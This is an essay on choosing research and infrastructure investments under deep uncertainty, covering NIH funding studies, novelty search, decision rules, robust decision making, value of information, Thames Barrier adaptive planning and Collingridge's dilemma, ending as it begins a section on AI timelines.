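None of these counts shows what would have happened without the money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues, estimates this. The NIH has separate budgets for different diseases, but its review committees are organised by scientific subject and score proposals for several diseases together. Of two proposals that reviewers consider equally good, one may be funded and the other rejected because one disease's budget runs out first. The economists compared research areas that gained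 funding by this kind of chance with areas that did not, and estimated that an extra $10 million produced a net 2.3 additional patents by companies. More than half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. The health agency should expect its vaccine research to have unintended uses too, and a payoff table that counts only the intended use will undervalue it.

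Reviewers have some ability to pick good projects. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared the scores that NIH reviewers had given to more than 130,000 successful proposals with what the projects went on to produce. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer later patents, even after allowing for the applicant's past record. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016, using only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best fifth, and found that the scores barely distinguished the more productive projects from the rest. The two results are compatible because reviewers can often tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one, but when money is short the decisions that matter are between strong proposals, where the scores help little. Neither group could examine what the rejected proposals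 would have achieved.

### When the goal misleads the search

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley go further and argue that setting an ambitious goal can make it harder to reach, because the stepping stones to a distant goal seldom resemble it. Engineers improved vacuum tubes to make better radios, and the first electronic computers depended on their work. Someone in the nineteenth century who wanted to build a computer, and supported only work that looked like progress towards one, would have passed over the vacuum tube. Lehman and Stanley call such goals deceptive, because a step that appears to bring the goal closer may lead to a dead end.

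*Abandoning Objectives* (2011) tested the idea with simulated robots. Each robot, controlled by a small artificial neural network, had a limited time to find its way through a maze. The computer tried out many robots, kept the ones with the best scores, made slightly altered copies of them and tried again. In one version, a robot scored well if it finished close to the exit. In another, called novelty search, it scored well if it finished somewhere that few earlier robots had reached, regardless of where the exit was. A third version chose robots at random.

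The harder of their two mazes has dead ends close to the exit, and the real route begins by leading away from it. The computer ran each version 40 times:

| How the computer chose robots | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 39 of 40 |
| At random | 4 of 40 |

Rewarding closeness to the exit was thus no better than ignoring the results. The robots crowded into the dead ends, where any change made their scores worse. In the easier maze, rewarding closeness did lead to the exit, but it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

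The experiment proves that a goal can badly mislead a search, but not how often this happens in research. Funders are probably in a better position than the computer most of the time. The computer judged progress by straight-line distance, which is a very poor measure in a maze. A person who could see the walls would measure the distance along the corridors, and the same goal would then be an excellent guide. Scientists often know some of the obstacles in their field. For example, an immunologist may know that a vaccine will fail unless someone first finds a stable form of a certain protein, and can support that work even though it looks nothing like a vaccine.

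Novelty search also needed many trials, about 35,000 on average to solve the hard maze. Each was a brief simulation, whereas a research project takes years. The maze also had a limited number of places to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, so that robots could wander off without end, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search that aimed for the exit succeeded in 2. Science has no such boundary, so a funder who rewarded novelty alone could pay for new results indefinitely without coming near anything useful, though scientists' sense of what is interesting presumably rules out much of the pointless novelty that a computer would accept.

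In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Lehman and Stanley accept that an objective works well when it is only a step or so away, which fits the Pentagon's experience with missiles. Of the health agency's projects, the vaccine for a known virus family comes closest to having such an objective. Their argument applies mainly to basic immunology, where it gives the agency a reason to stop asking each grant holder how the work will help in an epidemic, but no way to decide how much to spend on such work.

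They suggest that funders choosing between ambitious projects should sometimes support proposals on which reviewers sharply disagree, because choosing by agreement favours work that already looks like progress. The weapons study gives this some support. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering describes four cases in which other experts rejected an approach and its supporters had to move elsewhere and find new money. All four approaches later became dominant technologies, and a strict test of expected cost and benefit would probably have stopped them. The Office concludes that every field needs more than one source of funds, and that laboratory managers need some money to spend at their own discretion. But the four cases came from a search through successful weapons, and nobody counted the researchers who moved, found new money and turned out to be wrong.

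## Which option should be chosen when several futures are possible?

The health agency cannot know which virus will come or which research will stop it, but it must still choose a project. If it maximizes expected value and gives the forecast epidemic a probability of about 0.5, it will choose the vaccine, but the record of long-range forecasts gives it little reason to trust that number. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that need no probabilities, but these rules lead to different projects when applied to the agency's table.

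### Three rules and three projects

Let v(i, s) be the payoff of project i in future s, and p(s) the probability of that future. To maximise expected value, the agency picks the project with the largest sum of p(s) × v(i, s) over all futures, which is the vaccine at 52.5. An agency that follows this rule trusts its probabilities and is indifferent to risk, so it values an even chance of 100 points or nothing the same as a certain 50.

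Under *maximin*, the agency compares projects only by their worst payoff, the minimum of v(i, s) over all futures, and picks the project with the highest one. The worst payoffs are 5 for the vaccine, 10 for the platform and 30 for immunology, so it funds immunology. This extremely cautious rule suits people who could not recover from a bad result, such as a farmer without savings who must choose between a hardy crop and one that yields more but dies in a drought.

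Under *minimax regret*, the agency compares each payoff with the best one available in the same future. The regret of project i in future s is

r(i, s) = max v(k, s) − v(i, s),

where k runs over all the projects. The agency then picks the project whose largest regret is smallest.

| Project | Regret: forecast epidemic | Regret: epidemic from another family | Regret: no epidemic | Largest regret |
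|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vaccine for the forecast family | 0 | 55 | 35 | 55 |
| B: rapid vaccine platform | 40 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| C: basic immunology | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

This time the rule favours funding the platform. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) explains the rule in terms of people in the future who compare a result with what planners would have chosen with perfect foresight. Officials who expect to face a public inquiry have reason to care about that comparison, but patients benefit from the payoff itself.

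The result can depend on how the agency measures regret. Falling $100 short matters more if the best choice would have earned $200 than if it would have earned $1 million, so Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide each regret by the best payoff in that future. The largest relative regrets are then 0.92 for the vaccine, 0.75 for the platform and 0.70 for immunology, so the agency funds immunology after all.

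Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, described a less ambitious approach that he called *satisficing*. The agency sets a standard t and accepts any project i for which v(i, s) ≥ t in every future s. If the standard is 10 points, the platform and immunology both pass. At 25 only immunology does, and at 35 nothing does. The agency could instead look for the project that reaches 50 points in the most futures. The platform does so in two futures, the vaccine in one and immunology in none. Satisficing suits people who need enough of something and gain little from more, but the choice of standard largely determines which projects are accepted.

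### How far the choice depends on the forecast

Before giving up on probabilities, the agency can check which project would replace the vaccine if the forecast epidemic became less likely. Suppose the chance of an epidemic from another family stays at 0.2 and the forecast epidemic has probability p, which leaves 0.8 − p for no epidemic. The expected values are:

- A: 100p + 0.2 × 5 + 5 × (0.8 − p) = 95p + 5
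- B: 60p + 0.2 × 60 + 10 × (0.8 − p) = 50p + 20
- C: 30p + 0.2 × 30 + 40 × (0.8 − p) = 38 − 10p

As before, the vaccine is best if p is above 1/3. The platform is best if p is between 0.3 and 1/3, and immunology is best if p is below 0.3.

The platform has the smallest regret, but it has the highest expected value only within a very narrow range, partly because the chance of another virus is held fixed. It beats immunology by 30 points in either kind of epidemic and loses to it by 30 points if there is none, so it has the higher expected value of the two only when an epidemic is more likely than not. The briefing to the British health secretary implied a chance of only 46 per cent over twenty years. An agency that accepted this figure would never choose the platform on expected value. It would choose the vaccine if the forecast family accounted for at least 32 of those 46 percentage points,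 and immunology otherwise.

### Costanza's bet on cheap energy

Costanza's payoff table compared the policies of technological optimists with those of sceptics, and he used maximin to argue for the sceptics' policies. He wrote each of the four results as a history looking back from 2100. In "Star Trek", society follows the optimists' policies and the optimists are right. Scientists perfect a cheap form of fusion in 2012, and by 2100 half of humanity lives in space. In "Mad Max", society follows the same policies, but oil runs short and nothing cheap replaces it. The sceptics' policies lead to "Ecotopia" if resources are limited, with high taxes on using up natural resources, villages of about 200 people and a working week of 20 hours or less. If cheap energy does arrive, they lead to "Big Government", in which incomes become much more equal and regulators let fusion develop slowly.

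The table adds the worst scores and the regrets to the average ratings from his survey.

| Policies | Cheap, unlimited energy | Limited resources | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists' | Star Trek: +2.5 | Mad Max: −8.1 | −8.1 | 13.9 |
| Sceptics' | Big Government: +1.0 | Ecotopia: +5.8 | +1.0 | 1.5 |

Costanza argues that society can play this game only once, does not know the probabilities and ought to avoid risk. He concludes that it should compare the worst result of each set of policies, and Big Government (+1.0) is much better than Mad Max (−8.1). He adds that the sceptics' policies preserve options, because a society living under Big Government could still switch to the optimists' policies, whereas one living in Mad Max would lack the infrastructure for Ecotopia.

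The conclusion follows from the table and doesn't depend much on maximin. Minimax regret leads to the same policies, and so does expected value unless the chance of unlimited energy is above about 0.90. That threshold is about 0.83 for men and 0.94 for women, because men rated Star Trek at 3.66 and Mad Max at −7.11, while women rated them at 1.90 and −8.20. Both figures use the overall average ratings for the other two visions, which did not differ significantly by sex.

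The numbers in the table are harder to defend, because people who rated the Mad Max story were partly rating details added to it. These include an airborne form of Ebola that kills more than 2 billion people, and corporate armies that put down revolts. An optimist could accept that energy may stay expensive and still deny that his policies would lead to either.

In *Scientific Research or Advocacy?*, Vanclay (2000) objected to the emotive language of the descriptions. He suggested that more neutral wording might win more support for Big Government, possibly enough that people would prefer the result of the sceptics' policies in either state of the world. No decision rule would then be needed. The Swedes in the survey came close to this, rating Big Government at 2.32, almost as high as Star Trek. But Vanclay offered his suggestion as a hypothesis, and neutral wording might also make Mad Max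 less frightening, which would strengthen the case for the optimists' policies.

Costanza calls the chances completely unknown, yet he compares relying on cheap energy to jumping off a skyscraper in the hope of inventing a parachute on the way down. Anyone who finds the comparison apt already thinks the discovery is unlikely, and can reach his conclusion by calculating expected value. The table also leaves out mixed policies, such as taxing fossil fuels heavily while spending generously on fusion research. A government that could do both would have no reason to choose between the two rows.

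### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues at RAND wanted a method to help people find such missing options. They designed it for deep uncertainty, a phrase they took from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, using "uncertainty" for situations with unknowns that probabilities describe poorly.

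Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. In practice, this means the plan has small regret in most futures. The test is less strict than minimax regret because a robust plan can still fail badly in a few futures. They acknowledge that it does not suit everyone. For example, an entrepreneur willing to risk a great deal for a fortune may care most about the few futures that offer huge gains.

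Their method, robust decision making, works as follows:

1. The analysts and the people affected list the actions available, the factors nobody controls and the measures of success, and build a computer model that connects them.
2. They propose a plan.
3. The computer runs the plan and its alternatives through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors, and calculates the regret in each.
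4. The analysts search for futures in which the plan does badly, and work out which conditions cause the failure.
5. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.
6. When they can't improve it further, they calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

The fifth step adds something that the simple rules lack, because maximin and minimax regret can only rank the options already on the list. Suppose the health agency starts with the vaccine and finds that it fails if another virus family causes the epidemic. It might respond by splitting its money equally between the vaccine and the platform. If half the money buys half the benefit, the payoffs are 80, 32.5 and 7.5, and the largest regret is 32.5, which is lower than for any single project. The expected value is 48.75, or 3.75 less than for the vaccine alone. (Half the money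 may of course buy no working vaccine at all, in which case the split is a bad idea.)

### A plan for the twenty-first century

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method by asking what governments should do now so that economies can grow over the next hundred years without ruining the environment. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. The plans they tested sped up "decoupling", the fall in pollution per unit of economic output. They judged the results by four measures of human welfare, which differed in whether they covered only the North or the whole world and in how they treated the environment.

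Their first plan raised the decoupling rate by one percentage point in both regions. They compared it with 15 other fixed plans in 121 futures that varied in economic growth and in how fast decoupling would happen on its own. On a measure covering only the North, the plan had little regret in almost every future, but on one that covered the whole world and gave weight to the environment, it failed badly wherever growth outpaced decoupling. None of the other 15 plans passed on all four measures either.

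They next tried a milestone that required decoupling to keep pace with economic growth in both regions from 2010, whatever the cost. This looked much better, but a computer search for its worst case, starting from 500 randomly chosen points, found a future in which it failed. In that future, reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as past experience suggested, while the environment could tolerate nearly ten times the current pollution. Keeping to the milestone needlessly wrecked the Southern economy. The plan scored −7 per cent on the world measure, whereas a plan with no Southern milestone would have scored +6 per cent.

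The third plan, called Safety Valve, kept the milestone but relaxed it whenever the annual cost went above 1 per cent of a region's income. It did well in most futures, though the computer still found some in which it failed. In the worst of these, pollution kept rising because cutting it cost too much, and waves of epidemics devastated the South.

To decide whether such failures mattered, Lempert and colleagues generated 2,278 futures and found 51 in which Safety Valve had a regret of more than 2 per cent. The best plan in those 51 set looser milestones but enforced them at any cost. They then asked how likely the 51 would have to be for that stricter plan to have the lower expected regret overall. If each failing future is φ times as likely as each of the others, the expected regret of a plan is

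(2,227 × E₁ + φ × 51 × E₂) / (2,227 + φ × 51),

where E₁ is its average regret in the 2,227 futures in which Safety Valve succeeds and E₂ its average regret in the other 51. The two plans came out equal when φ was nearly 10.

A ratio of 10 to 1 is less safe than it sounds because it applies to single futures. With φ at 10, the 51 futures together have a probability of 510 / 2,737, or about 19 per cent. A government that puts the chance of a future like these at one in four should therefore choose the stricter plan.

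The team also asked RAND colleagues, standing in for the interested public, to suggest surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. They proposed a sudden advance in technology, a global epidemic and a generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing familiar to us. After adding the technological advance, the analysts found 61 failures in 2,264 futures, and the ratio at which another plan became better fell to about 5. Lempert and colleagues conclude that the surprises did not seriously challenge the plan. But by the same arithmetic, the combined probability needed to reject it fell from about 19 to 12 per cent, a considerable loss of safety.

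They present this as a demonstration and make no policy recommendations. Wonderland does not include education, for example, so nobody could use it to test whether better schools would do more for the South than any pollution target. The demonstration shows that testing a plan until it fails can lead to a better plan, since each version came from a specific failure of the one before.

Analysts have since used the method on more practical problems. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies it to long-term water planning, where past rainfall and river flows have become a less reliable guide. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) focuses on the fourth step, the search for conditions in which a plan does worse than its alternatives. It aims to make this search simple enough for city officials to use, and its example is an effort to reduce stress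 in Copenhagen through green urban planning. Building a model with the people affected takes a lot of work, and *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) explores whether generative AI can help.

*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) compares robust decision making with ordinary scenario analysis. It lists robust decision making's ability to work without input probabilities as a strength, and criticises using only a few scenarios or changing one factor at a time, because this misses effects that build on one another. In Wonderland's worst cases, for example, high costs in the South would have done little harm to the milestone plan if the Southern economy had grown slowly enough to need no extra measures.

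### Objections and replies

Regret depends on which options the analyst lists, so adding a poor option can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a fourth project to the health agency, a programme on chronic disease worth 85 points if there is no epidemic and nothing if there is one. It has the lowest expected value (25.5), the lowest worst payoff (0) and the largest regret (100), so no rule would select it. But it raises the best payoff without an epidemic from 40 to 85. The largest regrets of the other projects become 80 for the vaccine, 75 for the platform and 70 for immunology, so minimax regret now selects immunology. An immunologist on the committee could therefore get immunology chosen by proposing a project that no rule would select.

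Defenders of the rule can rightly reply that the new project shows how much the agency was giving up in quiet years. But the vaccine, the platform and immunology all fall 45 points further behind in those years, so the agency has learned nothing about which of the three is better. The statistician L. J. Savage, whose formula Lempert and colleagues adopt, recognised other faults in the rule. For example, group members can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to different futures, and a view held by one person counts as much as a view held by many. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid these faults by having the group revise its plans together and by reporting where each plan fails. This makes manipulation easier to spot, but the result still depends on which options are listed. Satisficing removes that dependence, because whether the platform provides 10 points in every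 future has nothing to do with chronic disease.

A more obvious weakness of maximin is that it ignores probabilities even when people know them. The agency would fund immunology even if the forecast epidemic had a probability of 0.99, giving up about 69 points on average to avoid a result that almost never happens. Costanza would reply that his case involves a single choice, unknown odds and a disaster, which is a fair defence when all three conditions hold. But an agency that merely dislikes risk can allow for it without ignoring the probabilities it knows. It could, for instance, value each payoff at its square root, so that a rise from 5 points to 30 counts for more than a rise from 75 to 100. The expected values are then 6.12 for the vaccine, 6.37 for the platform and 5.73 for immunology, so a moderately cautious agency would fund the platform.

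All the rules also depend on which futures the analyst includes. If the agency leaves out an epidemic from another family, much as British officials left out pandemics other than influenza, the vaccine's largest regret drops from 55 to 35, while the platform's stays at 40. Under minimax regret, the agency would then choose the vaccine, and it might call that choice robust without having tested it against the event most likely to defeat it. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to err on the side of including too many futures. Analysts can remove a future if they examine it and find it implausible, but they will miss any weakness that appears only in a future they left out.

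Their advice is sensible, but it gives far-fetched futures considerable influence. The worst case for Safety Valve requires Southern leaders who place no value on human health, and Lempert and colleagues expect that people in a real exercise might reject it outright. Rejecting a future amounts to giving it a probability close to zero, so judgements of probability enter the method through the list of futures, even if nobody writes down a number. The method's advantage is that people often find it easier to agree that something could happen than to agree on how likely it is.

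Expected value can guide a choice without exact probabilities, although the usual objection is that it needs probabilities nobody has. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, also argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast. But in the last step of his method, decision-makers are asked whether a probability lies above or below a threshold, and the health agency can do the same. If its experts put the probability of the forecast epidemic anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and agree on 0.2 for an epidemic from another family, the vaccine has the highest expected value across that whole range.

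If their estimates run from 0.2 to 0.6, expected value cannot determine which option to choose. At 0.2, the vaccine's expected value is 12 points below immunology's, and at 0.6 the platform's is 12 points below the vaccine's. If the agency split the money between the vaccine and the platform, its expected value would be at most 9 points below that of the best option anywhere in that range, provided that half a vaccine budget still produces half the benefit.

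## When is it better to wait, learn and adapt than to commit?

So far we have assumed that the health agency must choose a project today. If it could wait until it knew more about the next epidemic, it would probably choose better but start later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the better choice gains more than the late start loses.

### What information is worth

The *value of information* is the expected value of the best choice someone can make with the information, minus that of the best choice without it. Suppose the agency could learn for certain which of its three futures will come before it spends anything. It would fund the vaccine if the forecast epidemic is coming, the platform if the virus will be from another family, and immunology if there will be no epidemic. Before it hears the answer, the expected value of choosing in this way is

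0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 50 + 12 + 12 = 74.

Without the information, the agency's best choice is the vaccine, which averages 52.5 points, so the information is worth 21.5 points. This equals the vaccine's average regret (0.2 × 55 + 0.3 × 35), because perfect information would eliminate that regret.

If the agency has to wait for the answer, and the delay cuts every payoff by the same share d, waiting beats funding the vaccine now when 74 × (1 − d) is more than 52.5, which means d must be below about 29 per cent.

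Real information is less reliable. Suppose a surveillance programme identifies the right future 80 per cent of the time and each of the two wrong ones 10 per cent of the time. The agency should still follow its reports, but the expected value of doing so falls to 64.85. The information then adds 12.35 points, just over half the value of a certain answer, and waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the expected value by less than about 19 per cent.

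Information that could not change the choice is worth nothing to the agency. A study of the forecast epidemic's probability would not be worth paying for if the vaccine would remain the best option whatever the study found.

Delay reduces some payoffs more than others. If the agency waits five years, a vaccine that takes eight years to develop is still ready in year 13, but basic immunology research that takes eighteen years yields nothing usable within the agency's twenty-year horizon. Waiting for the surest evidence about which virus will cause an epidemic also means waiting for the epidemic itself, when a vaccine that nobody has started developing is of very little use.

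### Keeping a choice open

Waiting makes sense when a choice is hard to undo and useful information will arrive before the agency has to choose. Economists call the extra value of being able to choose later *option value*. If the agency could stop work on the vaccine after two years, get its money back and start the platform without losing time, it would have no reason to wait, because it could begin the vaccine now and change course when it learned more.

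Committing and waiting are not the only possibilities, because the agency can also do some cheap work early. Suppose that doing nothing until the answer arrives would cut all payoffs by 35 per cent. For the equivalent of 6 points, the agency could keep a small team on each project and reserve laboratory space, so that the delay costs only 15 per cent. (These figures are invented too.)

| Plan | Expected value if the information is certain | Expected value if it is right 80% of the time |
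|---|---|---|
| Fund the vaccine now | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Do nothing, then choose | 48.1 | 42.2 |
| Prepare all three, then choose | 56.9 | 49.1 |

If the information is certain to be correct, the small early investment is better than either committing fully or delaying. If it comes from the less reliable surveillance programme, the agency should fund the vaccine immediately. Officials who recommend "keeping our options open" should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn, when they will learn it, and how reliable the information will be.

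Early work can also produce the information. In the earlier case, the vaccine had only a 0.8 chance of working, so the platform was the better choice at 45 points. Suppose a small trial could reveal in advance whether the vaccine will work. The agency would fund the vaccine after a good result and the platform after a bad one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 45 = 51. The trial is therefore worth up to 6 points, and the agency could not have learned whether the vaccine works just by waiting.

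### Signposts and triggers

An agency that means to change course later should decide beforehand what would make it do so. Otherwise officials who like the present course can explain away each piece of bad news. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army, partly to deal with this. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime and would change it if they did. For each one they name a *signpost*, an observable event that would show that the assumption is failing. They also look for ways to make the failure less likely and ways to prepare for it.

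One such assumption for the health agency is that the next epidemic will come from the forecast virus family. A signpost might be a virus from another family spreading between people, and the agency could prepare by funding a small platform team. It would also need a *trigger*, the point at which it must act, such as three separate outbreaks within a year.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined adaptive policymaking with a way of mapping sequences of decisions. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a planner sets out a strategic vision, commits to short-term actions and establishes a framework to guide later ones. Any action may stop meeting its objectives as conditions change, and in a later chapter, *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) call this moment an adaptation tipping point. They usually draw the possible sequences like a metro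 map, on which the planner follows one line for as long as it works, then changes to another. The map also makes it easier to see which early actions leave few later options.

A trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time of the next action. If the sea rises by r a year and a new barrier takes L years to complete, officials must start work on it by the time the sea reaches H − r × L, where H is the sea height at which the current barrier becomes too low.

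Underestimating r can make the warning come too late. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, found in its review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate it would rise 10.8 centimetres in 30 years, so officials whose barrier takes 30 years to build might set the trigger 10.8 centimetres below the limit. But the agency plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, which implies an average of about 13 millimetres a year after 2018. The sea would then rise 10.8 centimetres in a little over eight years, and the warning would come more than 21 years too late.

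### The plan for the Thames

The Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates across the river in east London, has operated since 1982. Its builders meant it to last until 2030, but the Environment Agency now expects it to protect London until 2070, according to the engineering institution IET. Walls upstream of the Barrier keep out ordinary high tides. When the agency expects a tide to come over them, usually because of a storm in the North Sea, it closes the gates. Downstream, the walls have to hold back storm tides on their own.

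The Barrier is high enough to hold back a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, but that protection will gradually decline as the sea rises. The agency also wants to close it no more than 50 times a year on average, because each closure blocks shipping and takes time from maintenance. Higher seas will require more closures, so overuse could make the Barrier unreliable before it becomes too low.

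Several measures can delay the point at which the Barrier reaches its limit on closures. If landowners and public bodies raise the upstream walls, the agency can let higher tides up the river without closing the gates. The agency also intends to stop using the Barrier against river floods in west London by 2035, although this will increase the risk there. Better forecasts can partly replace building work by reducing the number of precautionary closures for tides that turn out to be harmless. The agency assumes that by 2040 it will predict every high tide to within 0.2 metres. If it can't, the walls may need raising sooner.

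The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, fixes how high the flood defences must be at each stage but lets the dates change. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check every five years how the estuary is changing and update the plan every ten. They track ten indicators, including sea level, closures of the Thames Barrier, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk.

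The Environment Agency has not yet decided what should follow the present Thames Barrier. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, such as upgrading the Barrier or building a new one further downstream. The agency will choose by 2040 and wants the chosen option working by 2070. Until it chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. Its areas of interest for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend, though it would need only part of one of them.

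Waiting requires that land and may not be worth it. Four of the options have very similar costs and benefits, so if nothing changes, choosing the wrong one would cause little regret and learning which is best would be worth little. The case for waiting depends on the chance that faster sea level rise, new buildings on a site or unreliable flood forecasts will later make some options much better than others. The agency considers all three relevant, and it has already found that storing flood water on marshes would need more reliable forecasts than it now has.

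### What ten years of review changed

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the results of the first full review. The main dates changed as follows:

| Step | 2012 plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose what will follow the present Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
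| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise defences upstream again | 2100 | 2090 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at the rates expected in the original plan, so there was no reason to change the 2070 date. The upstream date moved by 15 years largely because the agency adopted a higher projection for the future and a higher estimate of present spring tides. The agency also learned an important lesson about how slowly it and its partners work. It raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15, and it brought forward the choice of a new barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval.

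The number of closures would have been a poor guide. It varies so much with weather and long tidal cycles that by 2020 the agency had found no statistically significant increase. Only three years had more than ten closures, and one of those, 2013–14, had 50. An official who watched the annual count might have demanded new walls in 2014 and lost interest a year later, much as Japan's experts ranked health research higher during the pandemic and then lower again. The agency instead uses the projected height of spring tides to estimate when the average will reach 50 closures a year. Brand and Haigh describe a newer tool that simulates many possible futures and also accounts for storm surges, river flow and improvements in forecasting.

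The review also weakened the case for the two options the 2012 plan had favoured, upgrading the Barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. The economic case for the other options had become about as good, so the agency kept all of them open. If the government had committed to an option in 2012, it would have relied on a ranking that lasted about ten years.

This is good evidence that a review can change a plan before the defences fail, but much weaker evidence that the plan will work, because the agency has moved dates on paper and most of the building has not been done yet.

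### When the signal comes too late

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 (cited in Greenwich Wire, 2026). The officials blamed more frequent use of the gates. They also said a replacement could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*).

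If construction takes the full 30 years, work on a barrier needed in 2050 should have started in 2020, and work on one needed in 2060 must start by 2030. The officials were not named, and the published plan still gives 2070. But that plan leaves exactly 30 years between the decision and the date when the new defences must work, so every year that the Barrier's life shortens brings the decision forward by a year.

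According to the same reporting, the Barrier will reach the average of 50 closures a year in 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. If that is correct, the agency will have to overuse the Barrier, accept more flooding or get the walls raised much faster. Some people in the agency doubt that the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners have to take part.

The problem is the Environment Agency's limited authority, which more monitoring cannot fix. The agency maintains only 12 per cent of the fixed defences, or 39 per cent by length. In London, an Act of 1879 allows it to repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Outside the area the Act covers, it has no express power to force owners to do the work. The share of defences in the required condition fell from 98.6 to 97.5 per cent between the first two reviews, just below the target of 98 per cent.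 The agency can detect such a decline but may still depend on others to stop it.

It also depends on others for money. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the whole programme will cost about £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, around 50 per cent more than the agency estimated in 2012. The reported price of a new barrier alone is higher than that. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* notes that it is unclear who will pay, though the agency has said it could choose an option before 2040. If a trigger has no budget attached, reaching it may lead only to another report.

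Early steps can also commit a planner to one path unintentionally. The agency expects London to need a barrier with two sets of gates and locks for ships by 2120, whichever option it chooses by 2040. It would add them to whatever barrier then exists, so the site chosen in 2040 will probably be the site for the next century as well. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the population of the area covered by the plan grew by 14 per cent and the number of homes by 17 per cent. Each new home makes it harder to give land back to the river or obtain sites near the water.

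### Collingridge's dilemma

The British science policy scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem with new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people find out, companies, workers and customers rely on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy now call this Collingridge's dilemma.

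It is a strong argument against postponing regulation while companies sell a product, because the government learns about the product's effects but loses the power to act on what it learns. In the health agency's terms, d, the share of value lost through delay, grows with every sale. Once d exceeds the threshold, which is 29 per cent in the agency's case, even perfect information can't make up for the delay.

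A government that keeps a product off the market retains control, but it may learn very little, because many effects appear only when large numbers of people use something. In that case, waiting means going without the product's benefits while learning almost nothing.

Neither case supports a large early commitment. A government that bans a technology at the start, or builds its whole transport system around it, acts when it knows least. The dilemma better supports limited use, with someone measuring the effects and a legal power to stop it. A city could license a new kind of vehicle in two districts for three years and require another vote before extending the licence. Limited use may still fail if the harm takes decades to appear or if the first users become a powerful lobby.

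Both halves of the dilemma also have exceptions. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, when companies were just beginning to sell it, so early knowledge is sometimes available, and ignorance does not explain why governments allowed the fuel. Governments did eventually remove lead from ordinary motor fuel, but the last country to do so stopped selling leaded petrol only in 2021, which supports the claim that late control is difficult.

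Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For the health agency, this favours the platform over the vaccine. But the payoff table already includes the value of the platform's flexibility, so if the agency adds a bonus for it, it counts the same advantage twice, unless the bonus stands for futures that it left out of the table.

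## How do expected dates for advanced AI change which work is worth doing now?

The Environment Agency can measure the sea level at Southend every year and estimate when London will need a new barrier. People who work on the risks of advanced AI also face a deadline, but they have no comparable measurement, and their estimates differ by decades. Many still use those estimates to choose their work. A student may ask whether AI will do research better than she can by the time she finishes a doctorate. A funder may ask whether to pay for a new institute or for a report that officials can use this year. Both rely on an *AI timeline*, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect.

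If advanced AI arrives early, work done now can lose value in two ways. Some work comes too late, such as a safety test that researchers finish after companies have released the systems it was meant to screen. Other work becomes unnecessary because AI can redo it in days for very little money. That work may still succeed, but its net value is small because the world would soon have had the result anyway.

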